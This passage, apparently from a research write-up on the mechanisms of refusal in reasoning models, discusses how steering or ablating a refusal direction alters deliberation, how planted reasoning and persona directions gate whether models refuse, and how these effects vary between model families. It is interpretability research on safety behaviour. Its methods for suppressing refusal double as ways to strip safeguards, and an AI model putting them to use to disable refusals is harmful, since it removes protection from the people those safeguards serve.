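If it did, the direction may control how much the model keeps checking. Lowering it would then make the model stop before it had reviewed the request, and raising it would keep the model reviewing indefinitely, which fits both effects. We can't use the loops to tell which account is right, because steering the refusal direction also kept the model deliberating and ablation put some runs of GPT-OSS-20B into loops. These models may loop in response to many kinds of disturbance.

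There is also some evidence that a mismatch signal, if other models have one, doesn't always influence them much. When Yang, Lee and colleagues planted reasoning about the wrong question in distilled models, the larger ones usually continued it, although they could identify the same error when asked. Those models have no documented safety-specific training, so the gate might depend on training like GPT-OSS-120B's.

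*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) finds a similar arrangement in two chat models, where a separate direction for the persona the model adopts controls whether refusal appears. In both results, another signal comes between detecting harm and refusing.

Each of the two main experiments covers a single model, and the effect of steering varies between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions generally raised refusal rates, but the size of the increase varied substantially between model families and was largest in Llama. The distilled model that Yang, Meier and colleagues steered is built on Llama-3.1-8B, so vectors may account for more of its refusal than they do in other models. In GPT-OSS-120B, which learned to reason about safety policies, the reasoning text may account for more of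 the refusal, but the abstract gives no compliance rate for replaced reasoning without steering.
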